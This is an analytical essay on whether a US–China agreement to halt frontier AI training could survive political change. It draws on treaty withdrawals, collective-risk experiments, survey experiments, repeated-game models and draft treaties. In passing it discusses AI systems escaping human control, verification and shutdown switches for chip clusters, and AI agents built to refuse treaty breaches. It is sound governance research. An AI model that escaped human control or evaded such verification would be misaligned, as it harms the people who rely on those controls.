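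Most of the years in these studies also predate the current level of hostility between American parties. Mattes worries that in a polarized country, leaders may stop competing for moderate voters and start undoing whatever the other side did. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds suggests that Brexit and some of Trump's changes may be exceptions in a century of steadier democracies. They may also be the start of a new pattern. Trump's later decisions on the Paris Agreement and international organizations have made a new pattern more likely.

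*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, found by searching news reports and archives. The count covers treaty-based bodies with at least three members, a permanent staff and regular meetings. The total works out to three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, which is very few when the United States alone belongs to about 90 such bodies. Governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave.

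Their first analysis, from 2019, covered about 200 withdrawals since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other members had left. Nationalism was not the main cause. In the longer record, they still find that countries whose preferences differ from other members' leave, but they no longer think it normal for one withdrawal to prompt others. They add that countries losing relative power are more likely to leave because their bargaining position will only get worse, while rising countries can wait.

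The American exits fit the finding about preferences well, since Bush and later Trump had different goals from the presidents who had made the agreements. They fit the finding about power less well, because the United States left the ABM Treaty when it was far stronger than Russia. A government may leave an agreement because it believes it is falling behind, or because it is sure it would win without limits. Either belief would endanger a halt trigger, and American and Chinese leaders could hold them at the same time.

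About half of the countries that leave an international organization later return, as the United States did with the Paris climate agreement in 2021. The United States has also left UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, and come back twice, and a third exit is due to take effect at the end of December 2026. A few years' gap in membership does limited harm in most organizations. But during a gap in a halt agreement, companies could train the models the agreement was supposed to prevent, and rejoining would not undo the training.

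In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also show that when a country leaves an international organization, other states become less likely to sign future treaties with it. The material losses are small on average. A president who thought a halt was making the country lose its lead in AI would probably accept these consequences.

The same president might abandon an AI agreement even without a dispute over AI. In February 2025, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report, Trump ordered a review of every international organization to which the United States belongs. In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies at once. Only a few were formal intergovernmental organizations, but the list included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. An AI agreement could be dropped much as Biden's AI order was, as one item on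 a long list.

### How selection distorts the record

Governments choose which promises to make and rarely promise what they don't intend to do. Duck of Minerva points out that a good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement restrains anyone, since reluctant governments may have stayed out. The IMF even encourages members to wait, under a policy that von Stein (2005) examines in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. Members should accept Article VIII once they are satisfied that they probably won't need the restrictions they are giving up.

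The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the same problem. Both navies wanted fewer collisions, so the agreement's survival for 54 years does not show that a government ever complied with it unwillingly.

A change of government partly corrects for this, because the successor did not choose to sign. The result on Article VIII is therefore more useful for judging a halt trigger than its subject suggests, but it is not conclusive. Matching balances only the differences that researchers have measured, and a left-wing government might have avoided restricting payments even without a promise to the IMF, because restrictions would have alarmed investors.

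Datasets of broken treaties omit agreements that governments never made. They would not include a halt trigger that Chinese leaders refused to sign because they doubted American promises. Negotiators who do reach a deal may weaken it until any later government could accept it, so the agreements that survive elections may be those that required little.

The statistics also omit agreements that lose their effect without a formal exit. A researcher counting withdrawals would list the cyber pledge as a success because neither government has left it. The famous cases make agreements look less durable than they are, because a dramatic exit attracts more attention than decades of compliance.

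A halt trigger would make the evidence even harder to interpret. The ABM Treaty restricted both countries from its first day, but a trigger would restrict them little until a model met its conditions. Two governments might sign because each expected that to be many years away, and the agreement could then survive several elections. Its survival would be poor evidence of what a president would do when an American company had to stop a training run.

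## Experiments on shared danger and on public support for deals with a rival

Experiments avoid the selection problem that distorts the treaty record, because researchers set the conditions and can change one to see its effect. Two groups of experiments are relevant to a halt trigger, though neither deals with AI. In one, students lose money together unless enough of them pay to prevent it. In the other, Americans judge a fictional president who makes a peaceful gesture toward China.

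### Fear of a common loss

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave 180 students €40 each and divided them into groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

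A fair share of the cost was €20. At 90% risk, players in a group that shared the cost equally kept €20 each, while players in a group that paid nothing would keep €4 each on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target, though the others came close. One group reached it at 50% risk, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% were reasonable, since players in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 each on average.

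Fear therefore helped only when the players thought disaster was likely, and even then it worked only about half the time. Officials disagree widely about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. A new government that thought the risk was lower could shift its country from the position of players in the 90% game to that of players in the 10% game, even if the technology had not changed.

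Milinski's players could see what the others paid but could not discuss it. In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication mainly kept willing players from giving up when their group fell behind. It did not change the behavior of determined free riders, who let others pay. Regular talks between Washington and Beijing might have a similar effect on officials who already want a halt, but would probably not win over a president who doesn't.

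### One round with the actual payoffs

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested which kind of uncertainty makes cooperation fail. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play a game in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change.

Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, and a player who bought none kept the full €11. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

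After five practice rounds with changing partners, the students played once for money. Each proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Once everyone had seen these, all ten players chose their real contributions at the same time.

Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 chips, and each of the other nine contributes 15. A player who also contributes 15 spends €1 on cheap chips and €5 on expensive ones, keeps €5, and receives €7.50 from the group's 150 chips, for a total of €12.50. If the player contributes nothing, the group falls short, and the player keeps €11 and receives €6.75 but loses €15, for a total of €2.75. A player who expects the others to contribute their share is therefore worse off cheating.

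If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, only 200 chips make the group completely safe. But if nine players give 20 each, the tenth does better by giving only the ten cheap chips, because this saves €10 and raises the risk of disaster by just ten percentage points.

| Threshold | The other nine players | The tenth player | Group total | Tenth player's expected payoff, without the €20 |
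| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | Give 15 each | Gives 15 | 150 | €12.50 |
| 150 | Give 15 each | Gives 0 | 135 | €2.75 |
| 100 to 200 | Give 20 each | Gives 20 | 200 | €10.00 |
| 100 to 200 | Give 20 each | Gives 10 | 190 | €18.00 |

If all ten players follow the tenth player's reasoning, the group contributes 100 chips, disaster is certain, and everyone's payoff is zero.

The students behaved much as these incentives suggest. When the threshold and the loss were both known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When only the threshold was uncertain, all ten failed, and the average group contributed 77 chips. Another ten groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty also failed.

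When the threshold was uncertain, players were also less likely to keep their pledges. Only 18% gave at least as much as they had pledged, compared with 98% when the threshold was known. Players in that uncertain situation still pledged generously, averaging almost 16 chips, but mainly to encourage others to contribute.

Players still contributed when the threshold was uncertain, and 36% of them gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Washington and Beijing have behaved similarly so far. They have taken easy steps, signing declarations and agreeing to set up an incident channel, but have avoided the harder step of a halt.

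### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which varied the range of possible thresholds while keeping its midpoint at 150. The results cover 500 students, 100 for each range.

Their theory predicts a sharp cutoff, with selfish players no longer buying expensive chips once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 15.8 chips. Each chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 directly, for a net cost of €0.95, but it also reduces the risk of losing €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts that risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth only €0.75. The break-even width is €15 divided by €0.95.

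| Possible thresholds | What a €1 chip returns to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | Depends on whether it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. They should therefore not count as a replication. The three conditions in between are the new evidence, and they support the prediction.

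### What the danger threshold is for AI

Nobody knows at which capability an AI system would become impossible to control. It might happen when a model can copy itself, or much later, or because of an ability that nobody tests for. A president could reason as the tenth player did, believing that there is a point of no return but still approving one more training run, because a single run probably wouldn't reach it and the benefits would arrive soon.

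The result on the size of the loss is more encouraging. Washington and Beijing may not need to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as both consider it bad enough to prevent. But the students knew they would lose at least €10 if they fell short, whereas some officials doubt there would be any loss at all. Those officials are closer to the players in Milinski's 10% game.

Supporters of a halt could reply that €15 is a poor stand-in for a catastrophe. The dividing line does move with the size of the loss, and by the same formula, a loss of €95 would make full cooperation stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes how a treaty can hold when the benefit of avoiding a threshold is large enough, so that "nature herself enforces" it. If leaders thought that losing control would destroy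 their countries, uncertainty about where the danger begins might matter much less.

This is a good argument, but it depends on what the leaders believe, and neither experiment tested a loss that large. A government that expects frontier AI to decide which country leads the world would also give up far more by halting than a student did by paying for a chip, and a larger sacrifice narrows the tolerable range of uncertainty again.

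### Can a precise test stand in for a known threshold?

A halt trigger would replace the unknown danger point with a test result that both governments can read, such as a model copying itself in two attempts out of ten. That would help them decide whether the condition has been met, but it would not by itself make cheating unattractive.

The students could also have replaced the uncertain threshold with a precise target. They knew that 200 chips would keep them safe wherever the threshold fell, and 29% of the players with an uncertain threshold proposed that target. The average proposal was 166 chips, more than twice what the groups contributed. An agreed number did not deter anyone from contributing less, because players faced no penalty for ignoring it. Similarly, a government that secretly trained past the agreed test result would face only a small increase in a danger that was already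 uncertain.

A test would deter governments better if they believed that any model passing it was very close to causing a disaster. Researchers don't yet have good evidence connecting a test to the danger in this way. According to Climate Central, Barrett said that for the climate, uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero and never could. The 2014 results suggest a slightly looser requirement, since some groups succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, but nobody can measure how wide that range is for AI.

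Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early-warning signals can fail completely, give false alarms or arrive when few options remain. Chinese and Western scientists have proposed early-warning thresholds for AI, which could have the same faults. A false alarm would especially damage a halt trigger, because a new government could cite it as proof that its predecessor had stopped the industry needlessly.

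The other way to make a test effective is to attach a penalty to it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this for climate treaties and cite the Montreal Protocol, whose members protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement. A US–China agreement could cut off access to chips, materials or markets for a country that kept training after a positive test. Training past a positive test would then bring a known loss, even if the danger remained uncertain. But Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. Each government would also have to trust the other not to impose the penalty for unrelated reasons.

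### What students can tell us about governments

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the conditions at random, so the uncertain threshold, rather than differences between the students, very probably caused cooperation to collapse. More cautious players did not give more than bolder ones, which suggests that incentives mattered more than temperament, though students' attitudes to risk are weak evidence about a president's.

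EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* quotes the researchers as saying that real negotiations are more complex but have the same basic incentive problem. The problem may be worse for AI, because a free rider in Magdeburg saved a few euros and gained no power over the other players, while a country that secretly kept training could gain a military or economic advantage over its rival. The students also knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds, which governments don't know.

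Governments have some advantages over the students. The students acted once, without seeing what the others were doing, while governments can watch each other and respond over many years, as in repeated-game models. Two countries can also negotiate more easily than ten strangers. But the formula for the dividing line does not include the number of players, so having only two would not remove the incentive to cheat.

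Neither of the Magdeburg experiments directly tested whether pledges last, because the student who made a pledge also decided, minutes later, whether to keep it. A successor probably feels less bound by a pledge someone else made, so the 18% who kept their word when the threshold was uncertain may overstate how often successors would keep inherited pledges.

### Hawks, doves and a gesture toward China

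A president who wants a deal with Beijing also has to defend it at home. According to an old American saying, only Nixon could go to China, because his anti-communist record protected him from the charge of weakness. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested whether hawks, leaders known for favoring confrontation, have this advantage over doves, leaders known for favoring cooperation.

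The researchers surveyed 1,200 American adults in April and May 2017. Respondents read about a fictional president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half of the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises, and the other half that he had left policy unchanged. All the respondents then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

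Compared with leaving policy unchanged, the peaceful gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, according to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), an article by the same researchers. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. Mattes and Weeks (2018) explained that both kinds of president lost support if China took advantage of the gesture, and doves lost more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support, but the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing.

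The researchers found two reasons for the gap. Respondents were more confident that a conciliatory policy served the country when a hawk chose it, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

The foreign leader's reputation matters too. In a November 2019 follow-up survey of 1,455 people in the United States, respondents were less willing to accept reconciliation with a foreign hawk because they did not trust the other country to keep its word. Most Americans already do not trust China to regulate AI, so an American hawk might gain support at home because of his own reputation but lose some of it because of Xi's.

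The fictional president pulled back without getting anything in return, at least at first. A halt trigger would bind both countries from the start, so it might be less unpopular than the Arctic withdrawal. But it might be more unpopular once it took effect, because voters can more easily see a stock market fall or a canceled data center than the absence of an Arctic exercise.

### The Senate's price

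Most voters pay little attention to arms control. A Pew survey taken shortly before the Senate voted on the New START nuclear treaty in December 2010 found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Senators may therefore matter more than the public. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines their role using a formal model and historical cases rather than an experiment.

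In the model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted to comply with a treaty, but most senators don't. If a hawk signs, senators can infer that the deal is safe, because a hawk would not have signed a bad one. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the rival cheated, so senators learn less from a dove's signature and look instead to a well-informed and more hawkish colleague. That colleague can demand something in return for endorsing the treaty, usually more military spending in areas it does not cover.

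Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties:

- **SALT I and SALT II.** Nixon won approval for the two SALT I agreements in 1972, with only two senators against each. He promised the military new weapons, but he had wanted those anyway. For SALT II, Carter needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, who demanded that defense spending grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3% and announced about 4% in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he gave up on the vote.
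- **SORT and New START.** George W. Bush's treaty with Russia passed without a vote against it in 2003. Obama's treaty of 2010 was fairly similar but passed by only 71 to 26, after he had committed $85 billion over ten years to modernizing nuclear weapons.

The $85 billion doesn't cleanly measure how much extra Obama had to offer because he was a dove. He agreed that some modernization was necessary, Russia had invaded Georgia since the earlier treaty, and Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart. Two pairs of treaties also can't show how much extra doves usually have to offer. But they make it plausible that doves can get such deals approved if they offer enough.

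The concessions a president makes to win Senate votes for a halt trigger could undermine the deal. Senators might ask for more data centers, chip stockpiles or military AI projects, all of which would help the United States restart training quickly, and Beijing would notice. Kreps and colleagues also point out that few interest groups lobby on arms control. Many would lobby on a halt, so a president would have to make concessions to more people.

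### A government that wants dominance and opens talks

At first glance, Trump's government resembles the hawk in these studies. It pursues AI dominance, tightens chip controls and has agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing. If the survey results apply to his case, Trump could defend a halt trigger with less political damage than a Democrat known for caution about AI. From January 2027, he will also face a Democratic-controlled Senate, as Nixon did in 1972.

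The comparison is weaker than it seems because a hawk in the survey favored confrontation with foreign rivals, while AI dominance is largely an economic and technological aim. The record on AI is also mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. When Trump was preparing to meet North Korea's leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation could help him at home, while Kreps and her coauthors doubted it.

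Whether a president's agreement to a halt persuades people that the danger is serious depends largely on why they think he signed. If he had never wanted to give up an American lead, his agreement would be good evidence of serious danger. If senators thought he mainly wanted a successful summit, they would learn little about the danger from his signature.

A hawk's advantage in making a deal may not protect the deal from later presidents. In one encouraging case from the list of treaties that Kreps and colleagues compiled, George H. W. Bush signed START II in January 1993, and the Senate approved it by 87 to 4 three years later under Bill Clinton, a Democrat. But later Republican presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which Nixon had signed, and the INF Treaty, which Reagan had signed. A halt trigger signed by Trump might be fairly safe with a Democratic successor and less safe with a Republican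 who thought China was about to take the lead.

### Newer studies of AI itself

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment on AI rules in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed rules whose features varied at random, so researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Across the countries, people preferred international to national rules modestly for AI in workplaces and policing, and more clearly for military AI. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in China and the United States. These results are evidence that international rules are not unpopular in themselves, but it is easier to choose international rules in general than to accept a halt with a particular rival.

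*GPS-Bench* (2026) used AI language models to simulate the dispute over American chip exports. Each model played a government, company or other organization and received a description of that actor's record, aims and red lines. Over ten rounds of persuasion, the actors changed position in only 1 of 370 moves with a DeepSeek model and 13 of 390 with a Qwen model. When they could propose joint actions, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both the American and the Chinese side.

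The researchers then required every actor to include a rival as a partner, and 37 of the 72 resulting coalitions included actors from both sides. The actors proposed a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify and trade, and an exchange of computing power for safety measures. They did not trade access to the most advanced chips.

The simulation is weak evidence about real governments. The researchers gave the actors their red lines, so some of the stubbornness came from the setup, and language models learn how governments behave largely from what people have written about them. The simulation also concerned chip controls, not a halt. Still, like many of the students in Magdeburg, the actors cooperated when the sacrifice was small and held back when it was large.

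## Models and draft treaties: when a halt agreement holds and how it ends

Unlike the students in Magdeburg, two governments under a halt would choose again every year, so cheating now would mean losing the benefits of the halt later. This deters a government only if it expects the halt to last. A simple repeated game shows how much political risk a halt can withstand and how that amount depends on fear.

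### A yearly choice

Suppose a model has met the trigger's condition and both governments have stopped frontier training. Each year, each government either keeps to the halt or trains in secret. Its payoff for the year is:

- c if both halt
- d if it trains secretly while the other halts
- p if both race

D is the weight a government gives next year's benefits relative to this year's, so if D is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now. q is the yearly chance that politics ends the deal, for example because a new president withdraws. In the model, if either government cheats, the other finds out within a year, and both race from then on.

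Compared with racing, a year of joint halting is worth c − p. A government receives this now, and again next year if politics has not ended the deal, which has a probability of 1 − q. If V is the total value of keeping to the halt, then

V = (c − p) + D(1 − q)V

and so V = (c − p) / (1 − D(1 − q)). A government that cheats gains d − p once and nothing afterward. Keeping to the halt is therefore at least as good as cheating when

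(c − p) / (1 − D(1 − q)) ≥ d − p

When c − p is 1 and D is 0.9, a halt can survive a gain of 4 from a year of secret training only if 0.9(1 − q) is at least 0.75, which means q must stay below about 17%. If the gain is 8, q must stay below about 3%. If it is more than 10, the halt fails even if politics never changes. When leaders are more short-sighted, the halt can withstand less political change. With a D of 0.8 and a gain of 4, the limit on q falls from about 17% to about 6%.

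*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a random ending in a similar way. Two players choose between safe and unsafe development, and after the fifth round each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The supplementary analysis converts that chance into a discount factor of 0.8.

### How large is q?

If each four-year presidential term brings a 50% chance that the deal ends, the yearly chance is about 16%, which nearly reaches a limit of 17% a year. A limit of 3% a year allows only about an 11% chance per term.

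One published estimate comes from supporters of a deal at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In July 2026 the group released Plan A, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A co-author writes in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that a colleague put the chance of an international slowdown breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years at about 50%. That is just under 7% a year if the risk is constant. With D at 0.9, a halt could survive this risk as long as a year of secret training gained no more than about six times what a year of halting did. The estimate is a personal judgment, though, and it seems to cover every kind of decline, so q could be lower.

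Political risk is also concentrated at changes of president. Suppose the deal is safe for four years and then has a 50% chance of ending when a new president takes office. In the last year before the handover, keeping to the halt is worth only about 3.3, while cheating still gains 4. The deal would fail that year, and a government that expected this would have a reason to cheat even earlier. For the halt to hold throughout, it would need at least a 59% chance of surviving each handover. Both Beijing and Washington can easily do this calculation, because US inauguration dates are public.

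### What fear adds

The game so far treats secret training as a pure gain for the cheater. To include fear, let

d = c + b − rL

where b is the prize for racing alone for a year, r is the government's estimate of the chance that its own secret training causes a disaster, and L is the loss if it does. With b at 3 and L at 100, a government that believes r is above 3% gains nothing by cheating even once. It would keep to the halt in the deal's last year as readily as in its first, so q stops mattering to its decision.

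| Believed chance of disaster (r) | Gain from cheating (d − p) | Halt holds if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 17% |
| 1% | 3 | 26% |
| 2% | 2 | 44% |
| Above 3% | Less than 1 | No limit |

These limits are too high for governments with little fear, because they are based on a c − p of 1. A government that sees less danger in secret training would probably also see less danger in an open race, so it would gain less from halting. If c − p fell to 0.5 at an r of 1%, the limit on q would drop from 26% to 11%. If c − p fell to zero, the government would have no reason to want a halt.

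Cheating is deterred when the believed chance of disaster, r, exceeds the prize divided by the loss, b/L. People with different views of AI would choose different values for b and L. Someone who thinks that losing control could kill everyone would set L far above 100, and with an L of 1,000, a 0.3% chance of disaster would be enough to deter cheating. Someone who thinks the first country with superintelligence will dominate the world would set b much higher, and with b at 30 and L at 100, the believed chance would have to exceed 30%. The relevant r is also only the danger from one more year of training, which can look small when nobody knows where the danger threshold lies.

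Political change therefore affects the deal through both q and r. A new government can leave openly, and q rises if the other side expects this. It can also stay in the deal but have a lower r than its predecessor, and so find cheating attractive for the first time. Either can happen however strong the predecessor's fear was. If one government puts r at 5% and the other at 1%, the lower estimate determines how much political risk the deal can survive.

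Drafters can influence how much a country gains by defecting first, though they can't control what later leaders believe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler model to compare agreements. In this model, an agreement is more stable when it reduces the chance of catastrophe more and when the first country to defect gains less in the race. A smaller gain for the first defector means a lower b in the repeated game.

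### When one side expects to fall behind

The game also assumes that halting is worth the same every year. Political scientists have studied bargains whose value to each side changes over time. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that two governments can fail to keep a bargain they both prefer to fighting if one of them is growing stronger. The rising side can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so the declining side may attack while it is still ahead. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause such breakdowns in many settings.

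Suppose the game is changed so that one country's yearly gain from the halt starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each year because its rival is catching up, while a year of secret training still gains 4. With D at 0.9 and no political risk, keeping to the halt is worth 5.3 in the first year but only 3.8 in the fourth, which is less than the gain from secret training. The deal therefore fails in the fourth year, and it may fail sooner if both sides can see that coming.

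In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A on the grounds that shared fear doesn't settle which country should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but might make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

A pause can shift power even if nobody cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer pick up new ideas from the leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

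Faster catch-up leaves less time to discover cheating and respond, so the two countries have to spend more on monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the halt is worth to them, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the halt to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the deal impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to matching safety research that inspectors can verify, the original 18.9 months becomes 25.5.

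These dates are illustrative because Gan had no evidence for some of the most important payoffs. They also assume that the follower's secret advance is decisive once it passes the frozen leader, although with the same numbers the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. On the other hand, Gan solves the game separately for each review date, so the 18.9-month figure doesn't account for a government that expects the halt to end and moves early.

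### Inspection that reveals too much

Governments have good reasons to resist better inspection, even though it is the obvious remedy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without threatening the inspected country's security. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both. An inspector who can confirm that a data center is not training a frontier model may also learn how to steal from it or where to bomb it.

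The repeated game suggests that a halt agreement depends heavily on quick detection. If the other side needs two years instead of one to discover secret training, a cheater can collect the gain twice. With a yearly gain of 4, the limit on q falls from 17% to about 4%.

Gan finds that detection can deter cheating without being near-certain. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough, because a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of cooperation and ends up in an ordinary race. A cheater would still succeed 68% of the time, which would be hard to defend in the Senate. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm to security that concerns Coe and Vaynman.

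The Plan A co-author has roughly quantified a similar trade-off. Revealing more about AI research helps regulators and the public judge its safety but also helps secret projects copy it.

| Arrangement | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world | Progress that secret projects could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 90% | 38% |
| Auditors work in isolation and release agreed reports | 40% | 24% |
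| Auditors work in isolation and release almost nothing | 0% | 7% |

Scher and colleagues chose extensive openness between the two main powers in their draft agreement. A technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, including the declared locations of AI chips. Each government would also run its own verification effort.

The draft restricts inspections on suspicion more tightly. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country. The draft also requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so as written, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

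*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments rely less on inspectors by using AI agents built to refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. Such agents could make cheating harder for a new leader who inherited them, but each government would still have to check that the other had not replaced them.

### What three proposals provide

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal compared here. Finke's recommendations concern how a limit on computing power should end. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the Plan A scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

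| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Deal in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| Leaving early | 12 months' notice | 4 months' notice | Rivals can disable each other's new computing power |
| What the leaver keeps | No large groups of AI chips | Its chips, but a damaged reputation | A reserve in proportion to what each side had before the deal |
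| Ending the limits | Proof that developers can align superintelligence, among other conditions | Conditions that members agree on later | Restart in 2040 |

If a new president does nothing, the halt continues under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but under Finke's plan it lapses after five years unless the members agree to extend the limits or on how to relax them. This is the most important difference between the two for durability. A deal under Finke's plan that took effect in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2032, during an American presidential campaign. A hostile president could let it end by refusing an extension, without having to withdraw.

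With a fixed term, a skeptical president might wait for the agreement to expire instead of leaving at once, and a government might be more willing to sign. But Finke points out that companies could spend the last year preparing to restart. In the repeated game, a known final year is like a q of 100%, so only a government afraid enough to reject a single year of cheating would comply.

### Leaving under the three proposals

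Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let a government withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have endangered its supreme interests. The government would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sabotage or military force to stop it.

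If enforced, this nearly removes the reason to leave, because a government that left in order to race would lack the data centers to do so. But a president abandoning the agreement would probably not let foreign officials dismantle American data centers first, and the remaining members would then have to threaten a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that let Washington and Beijing permanently shut down each other's large chip clusters.

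Finke chose four months because of a different worry, that a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Without that risk, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, thinks a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold outsiders back.

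The withdrawal article in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not provide for temporary suspension, which may be more likely than a formal exit. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty without withdrawing, accusing the United States of breaking it. China has broken off talks because of disputes over Taiwan. If it stopped admitting inspectors in the same way, the United States would need to know how long it had to keep its own laboratories idle.

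Gan's model suggests that in such cases a government should be free to restart before the other could have caught up in secret. The time needed to catch up gets shorter as both countries add chips, so a grace period of eight months might be safe at the beginning of a halt but too long after two years.

### Ending the halt safely

A halt also needs an ending that a successor can accept, because a government that sees no honest way out has more reason to break the deal. Conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the limits include:

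- a safety research field with a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems
- established agreement that the methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

Each of these would leave much open to dispute. Changes to the main text would also need consensus in the Executive Council, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the limits in place. That would protect the halt from a reckless successor in one country, but it could also prevent a careful successor from changing the limits.

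Finke compares several release conditions and doesn't find one that is both accurate and easy to verify. A council of experts might judge the danger well, but governments might weigh the risks differently. Counting accidents is easier, but an opponent of release could cause some on purpose, and a low count with today's models would not prove that stronger ones were safe. Finke therefore leaves the choice to a new organization, which would propose conditions after the limits took effect. This makes the deal easier to sign, but governments that had not negotiated it might then have to settle its hardest question.

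Plan A sets a date instead, though regulators are expected to make many decisions along the way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures.

### Plan A's mutual threat

Plan A is designed to make breaking the deal pointless. New American data centers would be built in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy its own data centers as it left, and both would fall back on stored chips.

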